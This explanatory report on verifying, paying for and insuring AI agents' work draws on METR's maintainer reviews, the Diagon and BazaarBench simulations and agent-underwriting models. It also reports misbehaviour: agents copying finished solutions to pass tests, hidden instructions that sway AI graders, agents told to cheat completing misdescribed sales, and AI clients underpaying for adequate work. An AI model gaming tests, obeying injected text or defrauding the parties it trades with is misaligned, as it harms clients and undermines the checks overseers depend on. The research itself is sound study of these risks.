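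The sample was tiny and the researchers didn't work on those projects, so METR (2026) tried again with more tasks and better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes that AI models wrote for 95 tasks. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency. On average, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers' decisions than based on the tests.

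Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. How much these flaws in working code matter depends on the job. The billing company can tolerate ugly code in a program that runs once to move its records, but not in one that its staff must maintain for ten years.

The agents also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025, and later ones may do better. There is weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference mostly disappears when the comparison includes only the best model at each date.

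An escrow program that paid on these tests would still have paid for a lot of work that the client would have sent back.

An agent can also pass a test without doing the task. In METR's 2025 study, several agents found the human developer's finished solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. A client might not mind a copied solution that works, but the client would learn little from it about how the agent would handle a job nobody has done before.

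METR hid the tests from its agent, which made it very hard for the agent to write code that gave the right answers only in the cases tested. Signed acceptance criteria can remove that protection if they show the operator exactly what the evaluator will check. The company could instead sign a general rule, such as "every customer's balance must match", and keep secret which customers it will examine. If the company gave the operator a cryptographic fingerprint of the customer list beforehand, it couldn't swap in harder cases later.

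Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests for one particular solution, so the tests may fail another that is equally valid. METR found this in only one of 27 tasks where maintainers looked at rejected code, but an operator on an all-or-nothing contract would lose its whole fee each time it happened.

### Judgement by people and by AI models

Maintainers disagree with each other too. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. To adjust for this, METR divides every score by 68 percent, so a model whose changes the maintainers accept 34 percent of the time scores 50. Maintainers may have refused some changes because they were looking at old problems without their usual automated tools.

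The same maintainers judged the human-written changes about 90 percent of the way to acceptable on average, so details probably accounted for many of the refusals. A client following the rule from the New York pipe case would deduct a small sum for such details. With an all-or-nothing escrow, a careful provider with only one attempt could lose its fee about one time in three.

AI graders are much cheaper than experts, but there is less evidence on how well they judge open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) includes some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models scored philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff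 found none of them useful.

Billing is very different from philosophy, so a model may be much better at spotting an incomplete discount report. The second result gives clients reason to be cautious about having an AI model write their acceptance criteria, although criteria for a database move should be easier to write than a research test.

A client also needs to be careful with claims that an AI grader agrees with experts. Suppose an expert reads 1,000 discount reports and finds 900 good and 100 poor.

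| | Good reports passed | Poor reports rejected | Agreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader that passes everything | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 90% |
| Grader that looks for errors | 765 of 900 | 70 of 100 | 83.5% |

The first grader is useless even though it agrees with the expert more often. The client needs to know how often a grader passes good work and how often it passes poor work, because the operator's incentive to do good work depends on the gap between the two rates. These rates will still be uncertain if the experts are as inconsistent as METR's maintainers, because some of the grader's apparent mistakes will be the experts' mistakes.

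AI graders can also be manipulated by instructions in the work they read. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of security risks, *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*, that when one agent reads another's output, hidden text in that output can change what it does. A dishonest operator could use this against an AI grader, but not against an architect inspecting a building.

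In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers who got AI comments on code checked whether the comments were valid. Between 13 and 23 percent had let an AI model write review comments on its own.

### Evaluators who can be bought

An accurate evaluator may still be dishonest. Mao and colleagues describe how a provider in agent escrow could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. Somebody could also register many evaluators under different names to raise the chance that a client picks one of them, or interfere with the selection so that their own evaluator is chosen. Mao and colleagues consider such fraud more speculative than most of the threats they list, because few sources document it directly. They also expect it to be hard to detect, since the losses build up slowly over many jobs.

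Proposed remedies for corrupt evaluators include requiring collateral from them, watching for unusual approval rates, and drawing a committee at random. If one evaluator in five is corrupt, a provider with a single random evaluator has a 20 percent chance of getting a corrupt one. With a majority vote, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 10 percent for a committee of three and about 6 percent for a committee of five, but five evaluators cost five times as much as one. If the provider can register enough false names to control half the pool, the chance of a corrupt majority is 50 percent whatever the size of the committee.

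An evaluator's collateral deters it from approving bad work only if someone can prove that it did. If nobody repeats the evaluator's checks, it can approve everything and keep its collateral. Approval rates aren't enough to identify a corrupt evaluator, because one that approves 98 percent of jobs might just work with very good providers.

### When a check is worth its price

A check is worth its price to the client if

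q × d × L > k + (1 − q) × f × M

where q is the chance that the work is defective, d is the chance that the check finds the defect, and L is what the client saves by finding it before paying. On the other side, k is the price of the check, f is the chance that it rejects good work, and M is the cost of sorting out such a mistake.

Suppose 10 percent of database moves that pass the company's script still contain a hidden error. A specialist would charge $400 to look for it, find it 60 percent of the time, and raise a false alarm on 10 percent of good moves, at a cost of $200 each. If a hidden error costs the company $3,000, the specialist saves it $180 on average and costs it $418, so the company should rely on the script. If the error costs $10,000, the specialist saves $600, and the company should hire them. (The formula leaves out the effect on an operator that works more carefully because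 it expects a check.)

The fee enters this formula only as part of L. A client that scales its spending on checks with the fee, as in TessPay's tiers, will check too little when a low-fee job can cause costly damage.

Data on how long inspection takes are hard to find. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, spent about 100 hours studying 326 fixes that AI agents had proposed and projects hadn't accepted, or about 18 minutes each. They were determining why each fix had failed, so a maintainer who only has to accept or reject it may be quicker. If 18 minutes is roughly right, and a fix that passes its tests needs another 26 minutes of repair, as METR estimated, a person would spend 44 minutes on a job that would take 78 minutes by hand. These figures come from different projects and older models, but they suggest that inspection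 and repair can take up much of the time an agent saves.

At $80 an hour, 18 minutes of checking costs $24, which is reasonable for a $2,500 milestone but far too much for a currency exchange with a $2 fee. A client that buys thousands of small jobs can check a random sample and drop the operators that do badly, but a client that needs only one job done has to use an automatic check or accept the risk.

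### Reviewing twice as much work

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed.

They did so within ten months. The average active developer made 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Over the same period, the company's total changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

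| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra work by approving it without comment.

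The quality of the code didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that will be harder to maintain. The company's developers will also have to deal with the consequences of their own mistakes, unlike an outside operator.

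Public projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by about 8 percentage points. For "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30 percent. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written changes to the instructions that turn code into a working program. Developers accepted 61 percent of them, mostly right after the automated checks passed and without edits. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that projects accepted some AI-written changes without discussion, although such changes made the code substantially more complex.

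Other maintainers protect their time by refusing to review suspect work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes that maintainers had dismissed as "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made work. Maintainers closed most of these without a comment or review. A few said only that the work looked AI-generated. Some may have discussed the work in private or had a policy of not replying, so the lack of a reply doesn't prove that nobody read it.

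An overloaded evaluator can approve poor work or reject good work without reading it. Both errors reduce an honest operator's advantage over a dishonest one. A platform that sends every job to the same few experts should expect these errors as the number of jobs grows, even if the experts were excellent at the start.

### What is easier to check than a building

Agent work can be easier to check than construction because a client can often run an agent twice and compare the results, but can't afford to build the same house twice. Suppose two agents review the 200 discounts separately, and each gets 5 percent wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 19 discounts, and a person can check those instead of all 200. On average, both agents will be wrong about the same discount once in every two such reviews.

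That assumption is optimistic. Mao and colleagues warn that several copies of a model can share the same weakness. If the two agents have half their errors in common, about five wrong answers will get through because both agents agree on them. Using models from different companies should help, though they may still make the same mistake when a contract is badly written.

An agent can also log every file it opens and every instruction it gives. When a fault appears a year later, the company can look up what happened on the day of the move, whereas a house owner would have to open the wall. The Airlock keeps such a log for both sides to read. If only the operator keeps the log, the operator could edit it. A long log is also of little use unless someone has time to search it. Logs of the billing job would contain customers' private details, so the company would need to control who sees them.

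A client can try out digital work and then undo it, which is probably the most useful difference from construction. A company replacing its billing system can keep the old database, run both systems on copies of its records, and set the clocks forward. Running two years of bills might take an afternoon. An error in the second-year renewal discount, which one monthly billing run would miss, would show up as a difference between the two systems, even if nobody had thought to look for it. The comparison wouldn't reveal errors that the old system also made.

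The company would need to finish this trial before the new system sends real bills because, although it can restore a database in minutes, it can't take back 20,000 invoices that customers have already opened.

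## Do buyers pay for good work when they judge it themselves?

The billing company might pay a specialist to check a $2,500 database move, but it would probably read a $500 discount review itself. It could then avoid paying by calling the report poor. In construction, this temptation is strongest over retention, because an architect certifies the earlier payments. Clients who hire freelancers online face it at every milestone, and the platforms have detailed rules for clients who won't pay.

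### Milestones on Upwork

Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, requires the client on a fixed-price job to deposit the money for each milestone in advance. According to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*, the freelancer submits the finished work through the site, and the client then has 14 days to pay in full or in part, ask for changes, or ask for the money back. Upwork holds any payment for another five days as a precaution against fraud.

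Either side can lose the money by not answering in time. The deadlines below come from Upwork's help pages, including *How to respond if a freelancer files a payment dispute*, and from a guide by GigRadar, which sells services to agencies that find work on Upwork.

| Event | Who has to act | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Provider submits the work | Client, within 14 days | The provider gets the money |
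| Client asks for a refund | Provider, within 7 days | The client gets the money |
| Provider files a dispute | Client, within 5 days | The provider gets the money |
| Upwork proposes a settlement | Both, within 2 days | Either side can ask for arbitration |
| The settlement fails | Both, by paying for arbitration within 7 days | The client gets the money |

A client that ignores finished work ends up paying for it. A client that contests the dispute, rejects the settlement and then does nothing gets its money back, unless the provider pays the arbitration fee. If only one side pays that fee, that side gets the money.

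A client can also delay payment without refusing it. The 14 days restart each time the provider resubmits work after a request for changes, and someone replying to Robert I (2021) on Upwork's forum warned that a client can keep asking for changes to block payment. The provider would then have to file a dispute.

Upwork itself doesn't rule on quality. Dee S (2024), a client unhappy with a freelancer's work, posted a reply in which Upwork's mediation team said that an escrow agent has to stay neutral and can't release money by judging how good or complete the work is. The team can propose a settlement, but only an arbitrator from an outside company, Brief, can make a binding decision. Upwork normally has the client and freelancer split the arbitration fee.

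GigRadar puts that fee at $337.50 a side for claims under $20,000. Suppose the provider has a 70 percent chance of winning and neither side gets its fee back. If both pay, arbitration is worth this much to each of them on average, compared with giving up:

| Amount in dispute | Provider | Client |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | −$127.50 | −$247.50 |
| $500 | $12.50 | −$187.50 |
| $2,500 | $1,412.50 | $412.50 |

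At $300, the provider should give up, because the fee is more than the claim. At $500, the client should give up if it expects the provider to pay the fee. The provider would then collect $500 but keep only $162.50 after the fee, for a discount review that cost it $300. So an honest provider can lose money on a small job even when the client gives up, and a client that knows this may reject good work just to see whether the provider objects. At $2,500, both sides have a reason to go ahead, and the arbitrator decides who gets the money by judging the work.

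Small claims are much cheaper on Workana, another freelance platform. According to Workana's *What is arbitration and how can it be resolved?*, the platform settles disputes itself for $10. It can divide the escrow between the two sides, which suits work that is mostly right. It can also mark either side's public profile with a breach, so a client that rejects good work risks more than the fee. But $10 doesn't pay for much time to read 200 old contracts.

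Good figures on how often clients refuse to pay are hard to find. Upwork calls such trouble rare but gives no rate. Fairwork (2022), a research project that rates how online platforms treat workers, found that around a third of the workers it surveyed had at some point gone unpaid for a task they had completed. Both could be true. If every worker had done 20 jobs and clients had refused to pay for 2 percent of them at random, about a third of the workers would have lost at least one payment. The survey also covers many platforms with different rules, and some of the unpaid work may have been bad.

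### A market where agents judge each other

*Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which AI agents hire one another, inspect the results and decide what to pay. The July 2026 version has 25 agents, five running on each of five cheap, mostly small models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM 4.7 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent has its own instructions and software for one kind of work, such as coding or data science.

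The 234 tasks come from three existing tests of AI ability. This gave Liu and colleagues a score for every result, while the client had to judge the work without seeing the score. A round goes as follows:

1. Every agent receives tasks, which it has to pass on to other agents.
2. The others see the task, the reward and the client's payment record, and submit secret bids with a price and a plan.
3. The client chooses a bid. The winner picks an AI model to do the work and pays the computing bill.
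4. The client inspects the work and pays anything from half the bid to all of it.

Liu and colleagues ran the market ten times, for 24 rounds each. Every six rounds, the market removed the poorest agent and made a copy of the richest.

Each contract covers ten similar tasks because contracts for a single task weren't worth making. Writing bids, comparing them and judging results takes agents about as much computing time for a small job as for a large one. A client that uses an agent to judge its purchases will still find some jobs too small to be worth judging.

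Because Diagon guarantees the provider half the fee, an unfair client can keep at most the other half, whereas an ERC-8183 client that names itself as evaluator can take back the whole fee. But the guarantee also weakens the provider's reason to do good work. When only half the fee depends on quality, the smallest fee that makes an honest discount review worthwhile rises from $500 to $1,000, even with a fairly good evaluator.

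### What the clients paid

Clients underpaid for 14 percent of the adequate work (work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1). Liu and colleagues count any payment below 95 percent of the winning bid as underpayment, so the 14 percent includes cases where clients made small deductions as well as cases where they kept the full half.

Providers would presumably raise their prices to allow for this. If a provider expected to lose half its bid on 14 percent of its jobs, it would have to charge about 7.5 percent more to earn the same on average. Clients that always paid in full would also pay the higher price unless providers could tell them apart.

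The agents could easily recognise excellent work and obvious failures. They had much more trouble with work that scored above 0 but below 0.5, such as a batch of tasks that was partly right. For that work, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16, so differences in quality accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in what clients paid.

Correlations tend to be lower within a narrow range of scores, so leaving out the best and worst work may explain some of this weakness. The result is still bad for partial payment. Deducting a little for a few wrong discounts is fairer than all-or-nothing payment only if the client can tell roughly how much is wrong, and these agents mostly couldn't.

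The market nevertheless produced more value than when each agent did its own tasks. Surplus per completed task, meaning the quality-adjusted value of the work minus computing costs, was 1.58 times as high. Quality was also higher, and wealth was more equal. The Gini index, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one agent has everything, was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 when agents did their own tasks.

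Clients could have underpaid even though the surplus was higher, because an underpayment moves money from the provider to the client without changing the total. In a real market, providers that lost money this way might leave or do worse work, which would lower the surplus. Liu and colleagues also compared the two arrangements as complete systems, so the 1.58 doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving tasks to agents with the right skills.

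### Mistake or holdout

A client that underpays for good work may have misjudged the work, or may have recognised its quality and kept the money anyway. Liu and colleagues don't directly separate these explanations, but their results fit misjudgement somewhat better.

Clients paid at least 95 percent of the bid for 86 percent of the adequate work, although they could have kept half every time. A client that cared only about the current job would always have paid the minimum. These payments rule out constant cheating, but a client could still have paid most bills to protect its record and withheld money now and then.

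Liu and colleagues also told agents to be honest or collaborative, but neither instruction consistently reduced the payment problems. An instruction to be honest should help if clients are cheating on purpose, but not if they can't tell whether the work is good. However, small models don't always follow instructions, and an agent might have thought a low payment was honest.

A better test would have each client privately score the work before learning that it could pay less than the full bid. A low payment after a high score would then show that the client was holding out rather than misjudging the work. Better graders would reduce mistakes, but a client that already knows the work is good needs a reason to pay for it.

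One such reason is reputation, and the experiment offers some support for it. Clients that paid a larger share of their bids tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.438). Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the market pushes out clients that pay badly. Bidders could see payment records, so they could have avoided such clients or charged them more. But a more capable model might both judge work more accurately and earn more as a provider, which would produce the same correlation even if no bidder looked at the records.

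Pairs of agents also hired each other far more often than chance would predict. A client in such a pair has a direct reason to pay, because it may be working for the same agent in the next round. A company that only buys reviews doesn't have that reason to pay an operator that only sells them.

When Liu and colleagues replaced agents six times as fast, quality and wealth both fell sharply. This is consistent with agents behaving better when they have future work to lose, though the faster replacement also broke up working relationships. Agents in Diagon could not abandon a bad record and open a new account, as an anonymous client on a blockchain can.

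Showing agents which model the other side ran on had the largest effect of any change. They began to trade mostly with agents on the same model, and neither quality nor wealth improved. A client's payment record seems more useful to a provider than the client's identity, at least when that identity is only a model name.

Larger models would probably judge partly finished work more accurately. But they might also be better at noticing when they can get away with paying less, so the 14 percent might not fall.

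### Confirming before the goods arrive

A client's agent can also make the opposite mistake and approve a payment without checking what it is paying for. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*BazaarBench*, October 2026) studied this in a simulated marketplace for second-hand goods, where agents list items, haggle, arrange a meeting or delivery, and confirm the sale. The study doesn't cover services.

Wang and colleagues first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents on a single model. They then copied each market and ran the copies for another week with a different model controlling 20 of the agents. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and four OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B) this way. The 20 agents had ordinary instructions, instructions with tight deadlines, or adversarial instructions to cheat other traders out of money.

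An agent confirms too early if it does so before a parcel is due, or before a scheduled meeting without having inspected the item. The tested agents completed 88 of 1,457 agreed deals (6 percent) this way with ordinary instructions, 97 of 1,635 (6 percent) with adversarial instructions, and about 5 percent with deadlines. They tried to confirm early more often (188 times with ordinary instructions), but the platform blocked some attempts and other deals never closed.

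These counts include sellers as well as buyers, so they don't measure how often a careless client paid too soon. An AI model identified the cases. People rechecked a sample of its judgements on several kinds of failure and agreed with 94 percent.

The rate of early confirmation depended heavily on the model and the market. In the original 30-day markets, which all used ordinary instructions, agents confirmed too early in 31 percent of deals when running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 7 percent on GPT-5.5 and 6 percent on GPT-5.4-mini. A client choosing an agent to approve its payments would want to know that agent's rate. But the simulation has no physical parcels, so it can't show how often buyers would have lost money by confirming early.

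Adversarial instructions had a much larger effect on what sellers delivered. Among the tested sellers' agreed deals, the share that closed despite the item being unavailable or in worse condition than the seller stated rose from 15.4 to 33.4 percent. For GPT-5.4, it rose from 13.9 to 55.5 percent. The platform's completion rate fell only from 86 to 83 percent, so an operator of such a platform who looked at completed sales could miss most of the fraud.

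Most buyer agents couldn't have known that an item was worse than described, because the inspection tool nearly always returned a condition that matched the seller's description, whatever the item was really like. In the adversarial runs, the tool showed a worse condition than described in 38 deals. Buyers cancelled 31 of these and completed six.

Accurate inspection might also have removed most of the reward for cheating. The tested agents earned an average of $20 a week with ordinary instructions and $33 with adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues recalculated these averages assuming that every inspection revealed the truth and every buyer then refused missing or misdescribed items. Average earnings fell to about $18 under both sets of instructions. The original difference is somewhat uncertain because it depends on how the calculation treats a few items with extreme recorded costs.

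Some of these failures would matter less in services. With ordinary instructions, 126 of the 141 bad sales involved an item that the seller had already sold to somebody else, but an operator that sells two discount reviews can run its agent twice. However, while a marketplace can refuse any confirmation that comes before the delivery date, it has no comparable way to tell whether a client's agent checked the discount report against the old contracts before approving it.

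## Who loses money when an agent fails, and who could guarantee its work?

When a client rejects a discount report, rightly or wrongly, the operator doesn't receive its $500. That gives the operator a reason to choose a better model or check the work more carefully.

The operator usually bears the loss. The model's developer charges by subscription or by the token (a fragment of text), according to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026). If the operator uses $40 worth of tokens on a report that the client rejects, it still owes the developer $40, and will owe another $40 if it tries again. As long as the operator keeps the same supplier, the developer earns more when an agent fails the first time and the operator tries again.

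*Teaming Up with AI* suggests paying for results instead, such as one sum for each job candidate an agent screens successfully and another for each successful hire. One of its case studies examines whether such a contract can get a provider to use a stronger model when a cheaper one would be more profitable. An operator could try to buy from a developer on similar terms, paying $60 for each accepted report and nothing for a rejected one. If clients accepted two reports in three, the developer would still earn an average of $40 per report. But it would lose money not only when its model did bad work, but also when the operator gave bad instructions or the client cheated, so it might well refuse.

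### Offering money to a model

Some people propose paying AI systems themselves, so that a model would have something of its own to gain or lose. This differs from withholding an operator's fee, and there is little evidence on whether it would work.

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving small sudokus. Offering money for each correct answer made no detectable difference. The models already added perfectly, so the offer couldn't have helped there, but they solved only a quarter of the sudokus and had room to improve. No model received any money or had a way to spend it, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to payments it could use.

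The financial interests of the person a model works for can affect its decisions. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight models in 5,757 trials. Models that reported to a chief executive cut long-term investment to raise short-term earnings when the executive's bonus was at stake. Telling them to disregard the bonus worked better than a general reminder about disclosure or other stakeholders. An AI evaluator that reports to the client might similarly lean towards rejecting work if it knows that doing so would save the client $2,500. The client and operator could leave the price out of the evaluator's instructions, though it might still guess who benefits.

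### The price of a guarantee

Refunding the fee doesn't cover other losses, so the Agentic Risk Standard from Hua and colleagues adds an underwriter. For Andy's $10 currency exchange, the underwriter asks Andy for a $0.20 premium and the provider for $1 of collateral. If either refuses, Andy can cancel or go ahead at his own risk.

If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the underwriter repays Andy up to an agreed limit and uses the collateral towards the cost. An evaluator decides whether the job failed. The underwriter should not be the only one to choose the evaluator, because it saves money whenever the evaluator overlooks a failure.

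The standard leaves pricing to each underwriter, but Hua and colleagues tested one method. If M is the money at risk and p is the estimated chance of failure, the underwriter calculates:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

collateral = share × M

premium = p × (1 − share) × M × (1 + λ)

The midpoint, m, is the chance of failure at which the operator must put up half the money. The steepness, s, controls how sharply the requirement rises around that point. The loading, λ, is an extra charge for the underwriter's costs, capital and profit.

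In an example with $1,000 at risk, the chance of failure is 15 percent, the midpoint is 0.2, the steepness is 10 and the loading is 0.2. The operator locks up a share of 1/(1 + e^0.5), or about 0.378, which comes to $378. The underwriter could lose the other $622. Its expected loss is 15 percent of that, or $93, and the loading raises the premium to $112.

| Chance of failure | Operator's collateral | Client's premium | Underwriter's share of a loss |
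|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $182 | $49 | $818 |
| 15% | $378 | $112 | $622 |
| 30% | $731 | $97 | $269 |
| 50% | $953 | $28 | $47 |

The premium falls for the riskiest jobs because the operator's own collateral covers nearly all of the loss. A client therefore can't judge an agent's reliability from a low premium without also looking at the collateral.

### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15 percent. The typical job put about $55 at risk. Clients bought cover if the premium was less than their own rough estimate of the expected loss. Operators nearly always agreed to a very small deposit, but only one time in ten to a deposit equal to the full sum at risk. When an operator refused, the client went ahead without cover half the time.

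With no loading, clients bought cover for 45 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 61 percent, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. With a loading of 1, which doubles the premium, clients bought cover for only 13 percent of jobs and their losses fell by 24 percent. The underwriter made money at every loading of 0.1 or more, and finished with the most, $9,431, at a loading of 0.6.

Hua and colleagues are right to conclude that an underwriter needs some loading, a charge above expected loss, to survive, but the $1,412 debt is weak evidence for it. The underwriter in this test knew each job's true failure rate and charged exactly the expected loss, so it should break even on average, and different random draws could have left it with a small profit. The better argument for a loading is that a real underwriter has to pay staff and needs money for bad years.

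The reported 61 percent fall in losses also excludes premiums, so a client who pays $112 for cover and then suffers a covered failure counts as having lost nothing. Clients funded part of that reduction themselves through their premiums, and only the part paid from collateral shifted the cost to operators.

Failures fell by 12 to 23 percent because some risky jobs never went ahead. The simulated operators had fixed failure rates, so the threat of losing collateral couldn't lead them to check their work. The results therefore don't show whether guarantees make agents more reliable.

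An underwriter that misjudges the risk can lose much more. Suppose it estimates a 7.5 percent chance of failure in the $1,000 example when the true chance is 15 percent. It would ask for $223 of collateral and a $70 premium, pay out $117 on average, and lose $47 per job. In the simulation, clients used an underwriter that missed every sign of risk for 82 percent of jobs because it was so cheap, and it lost $67,483. The simulation counts claims against it as paid even after its money runs out, but a real client couldn't rely on being paid.

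*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to improve these estimates by working out likely losses from an agent's observed behaviour, where it is used, and how much the customer could lose. An underwriter could then charge less for an agent that asks permission before changing live records than for one that doesn't.

### Why builders pay less

The $112 premium is about 11 percent of the money at risk, while builders generally pay 0.5 to 2 percent of the contract price. Most of that gap comes from the simulation's 15 percent failure rate, which Hua and colleagues assumed and didn't try to match to real agents. At a failure rate of 1 percent, still higher than that of federal construction contractors, the same formulas give a premium of about $10, or 1 percent.

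A builder's failure also tends to cost a smaller share of the price. The surety paid $175,000 on the $1,000,000 building, while the simulated agents lose everything the client entrusted to them. With a 1 percent chance of default, the surety would expect to pay $1,750 on that building, against a premium of $10,000. The rest of the premium has to cover overheads, profit, and years when many builders fail.

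Sureties can also charge less because they turn away weak firms and try to recover their losses from the firms they do bond. An underwriter that did neither couldn't expect to offer agents the same rates.

### Buying a reputation

Many agents have only public ratings under the ERC-8004 standard, where a builder would have audited accounts. Almost anyone can submit these ratings. Xiong and colleagues studied more than 150,000 of them, made on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and found that most reviewers were probably not independent.

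| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Some reviewers got their first funds from the same source. This doesn't prove fraud, because many honest users could get their first coins from one exchange. But the ratings also show signs of automation, such as identical scores and labels repeated across many agents. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task.

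The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. The standard also doesn't limit scores to a fixed scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

Limiting scores to 100 would make manipulation only slightly more expensive. To raise an average from a to t, an owner would need

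n × (t − a) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 70 would need 20 more to reach 90. On Base, those would cost about five cents.

ERC-8004's designers warn against using the raw average and expect outside services to filter the ratings. Xiong and colleagues go further, recommending a median, a limit on each reviewer's influence, and ratings tied to completed payments. They also suggest making influence more expensive, for example by requiring reviewers to put up a deposit they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. These changes would make ratings harder to fake, but an owner could still pay its own agent for fake jobs, so an underwriter would have to find out who the customers were.

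### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

Even a record of honest work may not predict what an operator does next. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning fees or steal the money clients entrusted to it and start again. A better reputation brings the agent more business, which increases both what it would lose by cheating and what it could steal.

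In the simplest version, where reputations change very slowly and there is no collateral, temptation grows with reputation if

θ × d > f

where θ is the share of clients' money the agent can take, f is its fee as a share of that money, and d is how much less it values income one period later.

Suppose an agent exchanges $10,000 of currency a month for a 2 percent fee, and could steal all of it. If its operator values each month's income 3 percent less than the previous month's, honest work is worth $200/0.03, or about $6,667, while theft is worth $10,000. If the agent's reputation improves and its business doubles, the advantage of theft also doubles, from $3,333 to $6,667. At the original volume, a more patient operator, with a monthly discount of 1 percent, would value honest work at $20,000 and have good reason to protect its record.

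These figures exclude what the operator could earn under a new name. Cheap fake ratings would let it rebuild its reputation faster, making theft more attractive. Gatta and colleagues also find that cheating is more profitable when the operator can keep part of its old reputation than when it must start from nothing. One bad rating barely affects a long record, so a marketplace would need to close the account rather than add the complaint to the average.

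Collateral can make honest work worth more than theft. Suppose the operator must lock up $5,000, which it forfeits if it steals, and locking up that money costs it $25 a month. Theft is now worth $5,000 and honest work about $5,833. But the monthly cost reduces the value of staying honest, and if it is high enough, extra collateral can make theft relatively more attractive.

The client can also make theft less profitable by releasing the $10,000 only $1,000 at a time. Theft is then worth $1,000, while honest work is still worth $6,667. Staged payment may therefore deter theft better than a reputation system, at least for work that the client can divide into small parts and check quickly.

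### Many agents, one model

The simulated jobs fail independently. An underwriter that sells 100 of the $1,000 policies collects about $11,200 in premiums and can afford 18 failures. It expects 15 but has about a one in six chance of having more than 18. With 10,000 policies, it can afford 1,800 failures and expects 1,500, so a loss from ordinary bad luck is extremely unlikely.

Suppose every agent runs on the same model, and an update makes it misread a common type of invoice. If all 100 jobs fail, the underwriter owes about $62,000 after using the collateral, more than five times its premiums. Selling 10,000 policies doesn't help, because the loss rises to $6.2 million while premiums rise to only $1.1 million.

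Sureties have a milder version of this problem when a recession bankrupts many builders at once, but one builder's bad concrete doesn't weaken another's walls. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments. An underwriter could limit how many of its policies depend on each model, but with so few suppliers it couldn't spread the risk very far.

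Trout, who works for an AI insurer, and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at these model suppliers. This would protect the insurer, but the client would have no cover when many other companies' agents were failing too and help was hard to find. The operator might also be unable to pay, since all its other clients could be claiming at the same time.

Past losses are also a poor guide for setting prices. According to figures Trout and colleagues cite, the length of task that agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims may involve models that nobody uses any more. They suggest that insurers base prices on performance tests. An insurer can repeat those tests after each update, though agents may do worse on real work than on tests.

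### Operators with nothing to recover

An underwriter may be unable to recover a loss from an anonymous operator, or from a company that rents its model and has no money, so it asks for collateral in advance.

The deposits make the guarantee expensive for honest operators. An operator running fifty of the $1,000 jobs at once would have to lock up about $19,000, whereas a bonded builder normally sets nothing aside. Large operators could presumably afford this, but a small one with a good agent might have to turn down work.

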